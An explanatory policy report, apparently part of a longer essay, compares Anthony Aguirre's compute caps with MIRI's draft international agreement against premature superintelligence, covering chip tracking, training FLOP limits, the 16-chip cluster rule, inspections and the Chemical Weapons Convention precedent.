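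MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full version of its draft, is less hopeful. It says that current technology probably has flaws that would let owners get around remote monitoring. It cites a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report estimated that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could hold up against a competent state, provided that the state would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might be ready within months.

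MIRI's researchers knew of no significant progress in more than a year since that report, so in November 2025 they estimated that robust designs were still two to five years away, which would mean late 2027 to late 2030. The chips would then have to reach data centers. Aarne and colleagues thought this might take four years for new secure chips, while MIRI's researchers hope that engineers could refit existing ones in one or two.

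Aguirre's claim and MIRI's can both be right, because a first version of the locks need not be robust. Locks that a smuggler can't break would be enough to make export controls much easier to enforce, but an agreement between rival powers needs locks that a state can't break. Aguirre seems to accept that these don't exist yet, and in *Engineering the future*, another chapter of the essay, he calls for a major US program to develop them.

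The refit would also still depend on some form of registry. MIRI's estimate of one to two years assumes that the chips are already being tracked, since engineers can't add locks to chips they can't find. Aguirre suggests sending out the first controls as software updates, but an owner who wanted to evade them could decline to install them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of ways to check compliance, includes both a registry, which owners would update at every sale, and a refit, in which engineers would use updates and operating licences to restrict existing chips to inference.

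MIRI's researchers argue that the old chips will still matter despite the stock's rapid growth, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s without locks, about 0.2 percent of the world's stock, could reach Aguirre's cap in about ten months. MIRI's draft therefore relies on inspectors stationed at the sites until the technology matures.

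### What companies and Congress had done by late 2026

Most of the progress since Aguirre's essay has been in verifying where chips are. Engineers have demonstrated location checks based on signal delay on H100s, according to Dorsey's Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. The company has not said whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

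The most careful public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in September 2026. They compared several methods and concluded that timed signals would work best, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They expect the cost to be manageable but not trivial, and think the system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also warn that the method has significant shortcomings, which they believe have received too little attention. They also recommend having a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. In Aguirre's plan, the company that sells the chips would run them by default.

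The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. Location signals or periodic audits of the buyer's site could serve as the mechanism. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the audits don't have to be random or unannounced, so a buyer could move chips before the auditors arrive.

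The industry has given mixed signals about whether the requirements are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Newsroom America noted that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

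The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, though its chances were improving. Lawmakers were negotiating whether to attach it to the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said agreement was growing on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

Even if it passes, the act will cover only a small part of what Aguirre needs. It applies to chips sent to foreign countries, but most AI compute goes to the United States. A ban that Beijing could trust would have to cover American data centers too. The act would also not require any way to switch chips off, a point its supporters stress. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites a clause under which the bill cannot be read to require kill switches or geofencing, which disables a chip outside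 a permitted area. Aguirre's expiring licence is a kill switch, and his location control would let chips shut down if they were in the wrong place.

Many security specialists distrust controls of this kind. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the act, compares it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in back door. The US government had promised the chip was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The comparison fits location signals poorly, because they give nobody access to the data on a chip. It fits Aguirre's licences better, because chip owners would also look for ways around them. Anyone who stole a governor's signing key could keep forbidden chips running, and jamming the governor's servers could stop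 lawful chips, including those in hospitals and banks.

### Why the caps would wear out

Even locks that worked perfectly would limit only compute, and the same compute produces more capable systems every year. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that held for the most capable systems, he writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". At that rate, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP set in March 2025 would have had to fall to about 2 × 10²⁶ by December 2026 to hold ability at the same level.

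Aguirre is blunter in *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?*, on a companion website, where he writes that compute rules "won't work forever" because cheaper and better hardware will make it hard to tell the development of useful tools from work that could lead to AGI. He sees the caps as a way to gain time for research on controlling AI, and for the liability rules and safety standards to take over.

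The international agency could keep lowering the caps, but that would bring more and more hardware under the rules. Chips also get faster, so a threshold that takes 1,000 H100s to reach today will take fewer chips with each new generation. Aguirre acknowledges that the rules could eventually reach individual graphics cards. At that point, governments would have to put locks into hardware that people keep at home, or let much of the world's computing power go unmonitored.

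## MIRI's draft agreement: training caps and a registry of every large cluster

Chip locks that a government couldn't break are probably years away, so MIRI's researchers wrote an agreement that doesn't need them. Its training cap is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. It would gather nearly all chips into buildings that inspectors can enter, rather than control them remotely.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. Under the council, a staff of specialists called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, receive the records and propose changes to the limits. Its head could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a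 security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

For legal purposes, MIRI defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so under the draft, the parties would presume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

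### Three limits on training

The draft sets limits at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The rules apply to any process that adjusts a model's parameters through learning, including fine-tuning. The count is the number of operations the chips perform or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower it by using less precise arithmetic.

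Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four set thresholds, and MIRI's has the lowest threshold for a ban. Its threshold for government oversight is also a thousand times lower than in *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's plan. Only MIRI's proposal separately bans further training of old models.

If a company wanted to do a training run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, its government would first report the run to the technical body, with all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. The technical body's staff would examine the data under supervision. An American and a Chinese inspector at the facility would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and either could refuse to sign. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

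The technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Either country on the council could veto an exception.

The limit of 10²³ FLOP deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. No agreement could recall those copies, so the draft lets people keep using them and tries to prevent only large modifications.

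MIRI's limits are looser than Aguirre's in that they count only the compute used to adjust a model's parameters, while his also count the compute behind any AI-written training data. Under MIRI's limits, a company could have an old model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP write practice problems, then train a new model on them with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and stay below the ban's threshold. Inspectors would see the data in advance and could refuse approval, but they would have to rely on their own judgment.

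### Why the ban sits below existing models

MIRI's ban would have stopped the training of several models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ to train R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B. A run at MIRI's cap would cost around a million dollars, which many companies and universities could afford.

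MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for caution mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Developers have formulas, called scaling laws, that predict how a model's errors fall as compute increases. But those errors measure how well the model predicts text, and it is difficult to infer real abilities from them. The formulas also assume that methods and data stay the same. The paper compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

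They also thought the best models might already be close to dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. There were anecdotal reports of AI speeding up work inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The cap also had to allow for the time before an agreement takes effect, which MIRI's researchers guessed would be one to two years. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and they believe the recent trend is faster. At the slower rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025, the amount DeepSeek used for V3. By late 2027, it would match a 2025 run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost twice the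 compute used for gpt-oss-120B. When MIRI proposed the cap, it was below the training compute of 2025's near-frontier models, but a developer who obeyed it could soon surpass those models.

MIRI's researchers aim only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. They set the training cap below the frontier because they don't know how far above it the danger begins, and they acknowledge that even this cap is a gamble. People who worry mainly about unemployment might want a still lower cap, so that nobody ever trains a model better than the existing ones.

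MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for capping training compute below the current maximum. But under the draft, all models trained before the agreement would remain legal to run, however much compute their training took.

This makes the timing very important. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, and MIRI's researchers expect controls on use to be much more invasive. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much through ordinary use. An agreement signed today would also permit every model from the sixteen months since then, and the largest of those probably took several times as much compute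 as any they were considering.

### The 16-chip line

To back up these caps, MIRI's draft limits how much hardware people can keep outside monitored facilities. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each would be a covered cluster if they were in one building, but two would not, because 16 H100s don't exceed the threshold.

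The number 16 comes from the time a violator would need to reach the caps. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, twice its 16-bit speed. MIRI assumes that a skilled operator would get half of that in practice:

16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

10²² FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

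At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, as in the earlier examples, the two years would become five. MIRI's figures are better for setting a limit because they allow for a violator who uses the hardware efficiently. The table applies them to other cluster sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Days to 10²² FLOP | Days to 10²³ FLOP | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
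| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 73 | 731 |
| 1 | 117 | 1,170 | 11,700 |

The training cap and the cluster-size threshold have to be adjusted together. If the threshold were 100 chips, someone could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on unmonitored hardware in under four months. If better methods forced the technical body to lower the cap to 10²³, a 16-chip cluster would reach it in 73 days, and restoring the two-year delay would require a threshold of one or two chips. MIRI's researchers say the threshold might have to drop to eight chips.

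The 16-chip line already offers less protection against changes to existing models, because the cap on those changes is only 10²³ FLOP. The owner of 16 chips could exceed that cap on a downloaded model in about ten weeks without having to declare the cluster. The largest models would be hard to fit on 16 chips, but many useful ones would fit. MIRI's researchers accept that people could also pass the 10²² FLOP threshold on small clusters, because models of that size have seemed harmless so far.

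MIRI had practical reasons not to set the threshold below 16 H100s. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own them. MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Smaller clusters are also harder to find, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't monitor even 16-chip clusters reliably. Its researchers hope that somebody would notice a training run that lasted two years, which would be longer than any so far.

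The original definition left another gap, because someone could train a model over the internet using many small sites, each below the threshold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit. A cluster is now covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Nine chips with the H100's speed but twice its memory would exceed that limit.

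### The case for finding old chips

Sixteen-chip clusters are only a problem if there are chips outside the monitoring system, and that problem might fade as newer chips come into use. If sales have continued at the estimated pace, most of the computing power in use at the end of 2026 will come from chips less than a year old. Governments could therefore register chips as they leave the factory and let the old ones become irrelevant, which would be much easier than searching for millions of them.

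MIRI's researchers reject registering only new chips because even a small share of the old ones would be dangerous. If governments registered every chip made from January 2027 but ignored the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents sold before then, a secret project with one percent of the old chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 34 minutes.

MIRI's low cap makes the search for old chips more urgent. At MIRI's assumed speeds, 32 hidden H100s could break its ban within a year, while breaking Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take about 32,000. With a higher cap, many more chips can therefore go missing before they are enough to break it, but developers can also legally train more capable models.

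AI chips typically last only a few years, so the existing stock would eventually wear out. But a secret cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the agreement's training cap in only 12 days.

MIRI's researchers also considered asking owners to hand in their chips voluntarily. They think some would refuse, and that even governments acting in good faith would not believe each other. China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors also can't check how an owner is using a chip if they don't know where it is.

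MIRI's researchers want governments to start looking for chips soon. They think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist in 2025, but that governments may build them as they come to see superintelligence as a matter of national power. Each year of delay also adds to the number of chips to find.

### Declaring clusters and gathering them up

Article V of the draft gives each government 120 days from the agreement's start to locate every covered cluster on its territory, bring the chips into declared facilities and send a register to the technical body. Many governments would probably miss this deadline, since MIRI's appendix allows up to two years to find the smallest clusters.

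The register would have to list the location, type and quantity of all AI chips in covered clusters, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available. It would also have to describe how the chips are connected, since fast connections make large training runs possible. Governments would have to send an updated version at least every 90 days. The owner's name isn't required, although early registry proposals treated it as essential. MIRI's draft makes each government responsible for all the clusters in its jurisdiction, so the technical body would take up any problem with the government rather than the owner.

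Most of the world's computing power wouldn't have to move, because data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally become monitored facilities on their current sites and remain privately owned. Their operators would need to install equipment to detect tampering and prevent anyone from removing chips, and they would have to move the chips out of any site they couldn't secure.

Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would usually have to move into larger buildings. A university lab with three eight-chip servers, for example, would give up its server room but keep its chips, which researchers would use over the internet, as they already use rented cloud computers. The lab couldn't sell one server and keep the other two on site, because the draft forbids splitting up clusters to get below the size at which the rules apply. MIRI's researchers don't consider this a heavy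 burden, but it would be heavier for people who handle medical records or other confidential data and keep their own hardware partly to avoid sending the data elsewhere.

Governments could encourage owners to move their chips by buying the chips outright or by offering cheap electricity to those who keep ownership. The US government could also force sales through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the receiving sites might need more capacity, and few companies could build a data center in 120 days.

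The number of facilities also has to be small enough for inspectors to cover. The technical body could require a country to merge its sites further, and the draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. It asks governments to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers, though MIRI's researchers accept that many data centers already mix them and might find it too inconvenient to change.

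Anyone could keep 16 or fewer H100-equivalents at home or at work, provided they didn't combine them with other chips, move them to avoid monitoring or use them for forbidden training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but owners wouldn't have to register. MIRI's researchers don't expect many loose chips to remain once governments have listed all the clusters, and they expect whistleblowers to help expose new clusters.

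The register is less useful for finding hidden chips because it leaves out chips outside large clusters. If an auditor subtracted the registered chips from the number manufactured, the remainder would include small legal sets, smuggled chips and bookkeeping errors, and the auditor would have no list of the legal chips to separate them out. Registering every powerful chip would fix this, and MIRI's researchers mention it as a possible stricter rule, but it would bring many more people into the system.

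### Moving and destroying chips

Once a chip is on the register, a government would have to give the technical body at least 14 days' notice before moving it, even within its own borders. The technical body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch. For a shipment between countries, both governments would agree on the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. In an emergency, such as a fire, a government could move the chips first and report the move as soon as possible.

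At the estimated 2026 sales rate of about 33 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly 1.3 million would be inside the 14-day notice period at any time. The technical body would need either a large staff or a way to approve routine deliveries in bulk.

Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction. Otherwise, an owner could report 1,000 chips as defective and secretly repair them. Inspectors would supervise the destruction, and owners couldn't salvage parts without permission. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to keep them away from repair shops.

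Gathering chips in known places makes it easier for other countries to watch them and to disable them if their owner breaks the agreement. But the chips remain intact, so a government that threw out the inspectors and took over a declared site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Building a superintelligence would presumably take much longer, but nobody knows how much longer.

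A stricter agreement could require countries to destroy existing chips and close chip factories. MIRI's researchers think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure, which would give other countries plenty of time to intervene. They decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI models. Their draft therefore depends on other governments reacting very quickly, which its inspection and enforcement rules have to make possible.

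### Following new chips out of the factory

Article VI would stop new chips from reaching undeclared clusters. Monitoring would cover each chip from the production of its processor and high-bandwidth memory through packaging, testing, assembly and sale to its installation in a declared cluster. If the technical body couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until the body could track it.

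MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because few factories are involved. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, probably at only two or three plants. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips made by similar methods because AI chips have much more high-bandwidth memory and contain circuits specialized for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. China would be a founding member, so the rule would also apply to the separate supply chain that produces Huawei's chips.

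The rule is stricter than Article V in one way. Taken literally, it requires every new AI chip to end up in a declared cluster, while Article V lets people own small sets and is written on the assumption that single chips will still be sold. Negotiators would have to decide whether a researcher could still buy four new chips and keep them in an office.

The Executive Council could also cap the number of AI chips produced each year. The cap would allow enough production to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but would stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. If chips lasted four years, replacing a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would take about 12.5 million a year, well under half of estimated sales for 2026. The agreement would let chipmakers stay open, but they would have to shrink their AI business drastically.

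Members could normally buy AI chips from one another with the technical body's approval. The machines that make chips would be harder to buy, because a country could acquire them, leave the agreement and produce chips for years. Each sale of these machines would need the council's consensus, so the United States and China would each have a veto.

The technical body would refuse nearly all sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. Those countries would also need its permission to buy other advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything made with 28-nanometer technology or better. That would include the processors in most modern phones and laptops.

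MIRI's researchers see access to chips as a reason for countries to join. Members could keep using AI chips and perhaps making them, while countries that stayed out would gradually run short of both AI chips and ordinary ones. Article VI wouldn't stop non-members from renting AI chips in member countries, because inspectors there would already be checking how people used the chips. The researchers suggest several stricter measures, including a ban on rentals, if these restrictions prove too weak.

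### Taiwan

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is difficult to fit into any agreement that China leads. MIRI's researchers suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan could similarly declare that it would follow the AI agreement and admit inspectors to its chip factories.

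The chip case is harder because MIRI's draft would give China a veto over the technical body and the production limits for Taiwan's most important industry, while Taiwan would have no seat on the council. Taiwan would also need a special status before Article VI took effect. If the technical body treated Taiwan as outside the agreement, ASML would normally be unable to sell it lithography machines, and TSMC would struggle to maintain production. If the body treated Taiwan as part of China, the US and Taiwanese governments would object.

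### Changes since the book's draft treaty

MIRI's draft grew out of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both drafts use the same numbers, including the three training limits, the 16-chip line, the 120 days to gather the clusters and the 90 days between updates. A footnote to the treaty explains that 16 chips is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe, but probably still safe for some time.

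The main differences concern who makes decisions and how much they can block.

| | Book's draft treaty | MIRI's November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Council of 15 countries, which decides mostly by majority | Council of the United States and China, which decides by consensus |
| Monitored training runs | Go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though it can extend the deadline | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
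| Transfers of chips | Agency must have a chance to observe | Technical body must approve and inspectors may observe |
| Annual chip production | No limit | Council may set a limit |

In the treaty, a new International Superintelligence Agency would do the monitoring. MIRI's researchers later assigned most of that work to the United States and China, which already have large intelligence services and would want to check each other's compliance. This makes the agreement easier for the two governments to trust, but less attractive to other countries. A hospital in Brazil that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP would need an American and a Chinese inspector to visit and sign off, unless the technical body had granted an exception for medical AI. If the United States and China had an unrelated dispute, either could hold up every monitored training run in the world.

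A version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that MIRI's researchers presented at a 2026 conference kept the training cap, the monitoring threshold and the cluster threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. In May 2026, MIRI published a summary with the same figures, noting that by 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed cap. The summary omits the memory limit from April, perhaps only for brevity.

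## MIRI's draft agreement: inspection of declared and suspected sites

Once governments had gathered their chips into declared facilities, inspectors would need to check what the chips were doing and look for any that governments had left off their registers. Article VII of MIRI's draft covers declared facilities, and Article X covers suspected sites. Under Article X, the United States and China could each block a short-notice inspection on its own territory, which seriously weakens the agreement.

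### What declared chips are doing

MIRI's researchers want people to keep using existing models, so inspectors couldn't treat a busy data center as evidence of cheating. Inspectors would have to tell training from inference, and no single check does that reliably.

Inspectors based in the building and tamper-proof cameras could confirm that nobody had added or removed chips or changed the cables between them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites as precedents the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites, and the US nuclear regulator, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material in one respect, because a company can switch a chip from answering questions to training a model without anybody touching it, while a government has to move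 or process nuclear material to misuse it.

Measurements of power, heat and network traffic provide a little more information. Chips that an operator has declared idle shouldn't be drawing hundreds of watts each. Demand for a chatbot usually falls at night, while a training run continues at full speed, so an unusually steady power draw might be worth investigating. But training and inference both use a lot of power, and an operator could schedule the work to make one look like the other. MIRI's researchers say only that such measurements can give some clues.

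Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would make large training runs impractical. Scher (2025) explained how this might work in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the agreement. An operator training a large model usually splits the examples among groups of perhaps 64 chips. Each group works out how the parameters should change, then exchanges results with the other groups before starting the next step. Groups that are only answering questions send one another almost nothing.

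For a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters, a group would have to send about 200 gigabytes at every exchange. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, each exchange would take about 27 minutes, and 10,000 exchanges would take half a year. A group writing 50,000 words a second for chatbot users would need only about 0.2 percent of that connection's capacity.

Scher wondered whether the limit would still work if engineers got better at training over slow connections. The draft would restrict research into such methods, but he considers the research ban a weak point of the plan because it is hard to verify. The limit also wouldn't stop training inside a single group. At the speeds MIRI assumes, 64 H100s could do 10²³ FLOP of further training on an old model, the most the draft permits, in about 18 days.

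To catch training of that sort, inspectors could have the operator declare what every chip had done and then repeat samples of the work on other machines. If the results matched, the declaration would probably be true. Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the work, as long as the operator couldn't predict which part. For example, a site with 100,000 H100s could do a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 0.4 percent of its monthly computing time. Inspectors would need to repeat about 770 random samples a month to have a 95 percent chance of including part of that run.

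Inspectors couldn't repeat the work without the model and the users' questions, so an AI company would have to give them some access to its most valuable property and its customers' private conversations. MIRI's researchers recognize that the checks would have to protect user data and military secrets, but leave the methods for later.

A perfect match would show that the declared work took place, but not that it was harmless. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do. Scher expects that to be much harder than spotting forbidden training.

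Nobody knows how well these checks would work against a determined operator. In August 2025, Scher counted three major papers on verifying how chips are used, one of them his own, and said the research was at an early stage. Neither his talk nor MIRI's notes on Article VII describe a trial in which an operator tried to fool the inspectors.

### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

Under the draft, if the technical body decided that its methods couldn't rule out forbidden training at a site, the operator would have to power off the chips, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. At a large data center, this would idle chips worth billions of dollars.

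Each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to shut down a data center. The US or Chinese government could therefore keep a data center in its own country running after the technical body had concluded that nobody could verify it. Remote off switches wouldn't solve this problem, because the draft would put any such switches under the control of the Council, which acts only by consensus.

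### Approving a training run

Under MIRI's draft agreement, checks on training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would begin before the run. If the American or Chinese inspector found a method that wasn't on the approved list, that would be a reason to refuse the run and evidence of forbidden research. The technical body would agree in advance on small changes the developer could make during the run. Afterward, it could test the model to learn how capable systems of that size had become, and tighten the limits if the results were worrying.

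The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors to decide. A company could ask its government to complain to the Council about an unreasonable refusal, but the refusing inspector's government would have a veto there.

Companies would also worry about confidentiality. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the facility, and requires the technical body to log its staff's access and guard against copying. But the body would also have to pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A Japanese carmaker that declared a training run would therefore have to assume that both governments could read its declaration and the technical body's reports on it.

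### Military and intelligence sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies own data centers they would not want foreigners to enter. Article VII allows the technical body to use more automated checks at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. MIRI's researchers think this would make governments more likely to accept the agreement, but concede that other countries might consider the arrangement unfair.

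Automated checks are the least mature part of the plan, and the on-chip controls that would make them trustworthy are probably years away. Until then, inspectors might monitor sensitive sites much as the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's former missile plants after 1987. Inspectors at the gates could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them, but couldn't enter the plants. That was enough to detect a large missile on a truck, but someone could carry a trained model out of a building on a storage device that fits in a pocket.

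MIRI's researchers also acknowledge that states may be unable to gather intelligence on what their rivals do inside military facilities. Because these sites would also have the lightest inspections, a government that wanted to break the agreement would have good reason to do so at a military base.

### Asking to inspect a suspected site

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site suspected of breaking an agreement. Suppose American analysts believed that a warehouse near Chengdu contained 5,000 undeclared H100s. Washington could first ask Beijing to explain, and Beijing would have to do so within five days. In five days, that many chips could complete two forbidden runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

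The United States could request a challenge inspection if the explanation didn't satisfy it or if it preferred not to ask for one. The request would need credible information about dangerous AI activities and consensus approval from the Executive Council. China would then have 24 hours to open the warehouse. During that time, officials from another member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors would have to be acceptable to both countries and would report only what was relevant to the agreement. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, unless the Council changed the limit.

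The searches are a sensible precaution, because 32 H100s fit into four servers, which a van could carry away. But the 24 hours begin only when the Council decides. China is a member of the Council, so it would have known about the request for as long as the two governments had been discussing it.

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China, and the consensus rule would let each country veto any challenge inspection on its own territory. The two governments could agree to inspect a warehouse in Brazil over Brazil's objections, but if Brazil suspected an American site, it could only send a request to the Council, where the United States would have a veto.

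Either member could protect a friendly government in the same way. The draft permits new members to join the Council, and adding them would make this worse because each would probably also have a veto.

MIRI's researchers call challenge inspections a critical function of the agreement, because governments that don't fear detection may cheat. They probably chose the consensus rule because the United States and China, which they say would have to lead any workable agreement, are unlikely to let other countries vote inspectors into their military bases. But the annual limit already protects each country from harassment. The draft could let the United States and China each demand up to 20 inspections a year on the other's territory without a vote, and neither would face more inspections than the draft already allows.

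### The Chemical Weapons Convention

MIRI's researchers modeled the clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces. Unlike MIRI's clause, Article IX of the convention lets an inspection go ahead unless the OPCW's executive council votes to stop it.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft |
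|---|---|---|
| Who can request an inspection | Any member state | Any member state |
| What happens next | It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours | It goes ahead only if the Council agrees by consensus |
| Vote of the suspected state | None | A veto for the United States or China, no vote for others |
| Who chooses the inspectors | The OPCW's director-general | The technical body keeps a list, and both states must approve the team |
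| Notice | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country's point of entry | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
| Annual limit | None | 20 in any one country |

The OPCW's council has 41 members, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020), so stopping an inspection would take 31 votes. The council may stop one only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The state that made the request can't vote. The inspected state can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons and can propose alternatives to full access, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied.

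The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that no member state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. States have instead asked for special missions, which the OPCW has sent to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. These were less confrontational because the host country had often invited the inspectors, as the United Kingdom did after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

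Governments have passed up at least one obvious chance to request a challenge inspection. On April 14, 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, partly because one of the targets was a questionable choice.

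The OPCW's staff can't make up for the members' reluctance. The director-general told the OPCW's council that staff cannot start an investigation on their own, even when the allegations are credible (OPCW, 2025). MIRI's draft is a little better because the technical body's own analysis could lead the Council to propose an inspection, though the Council would still have to agree.

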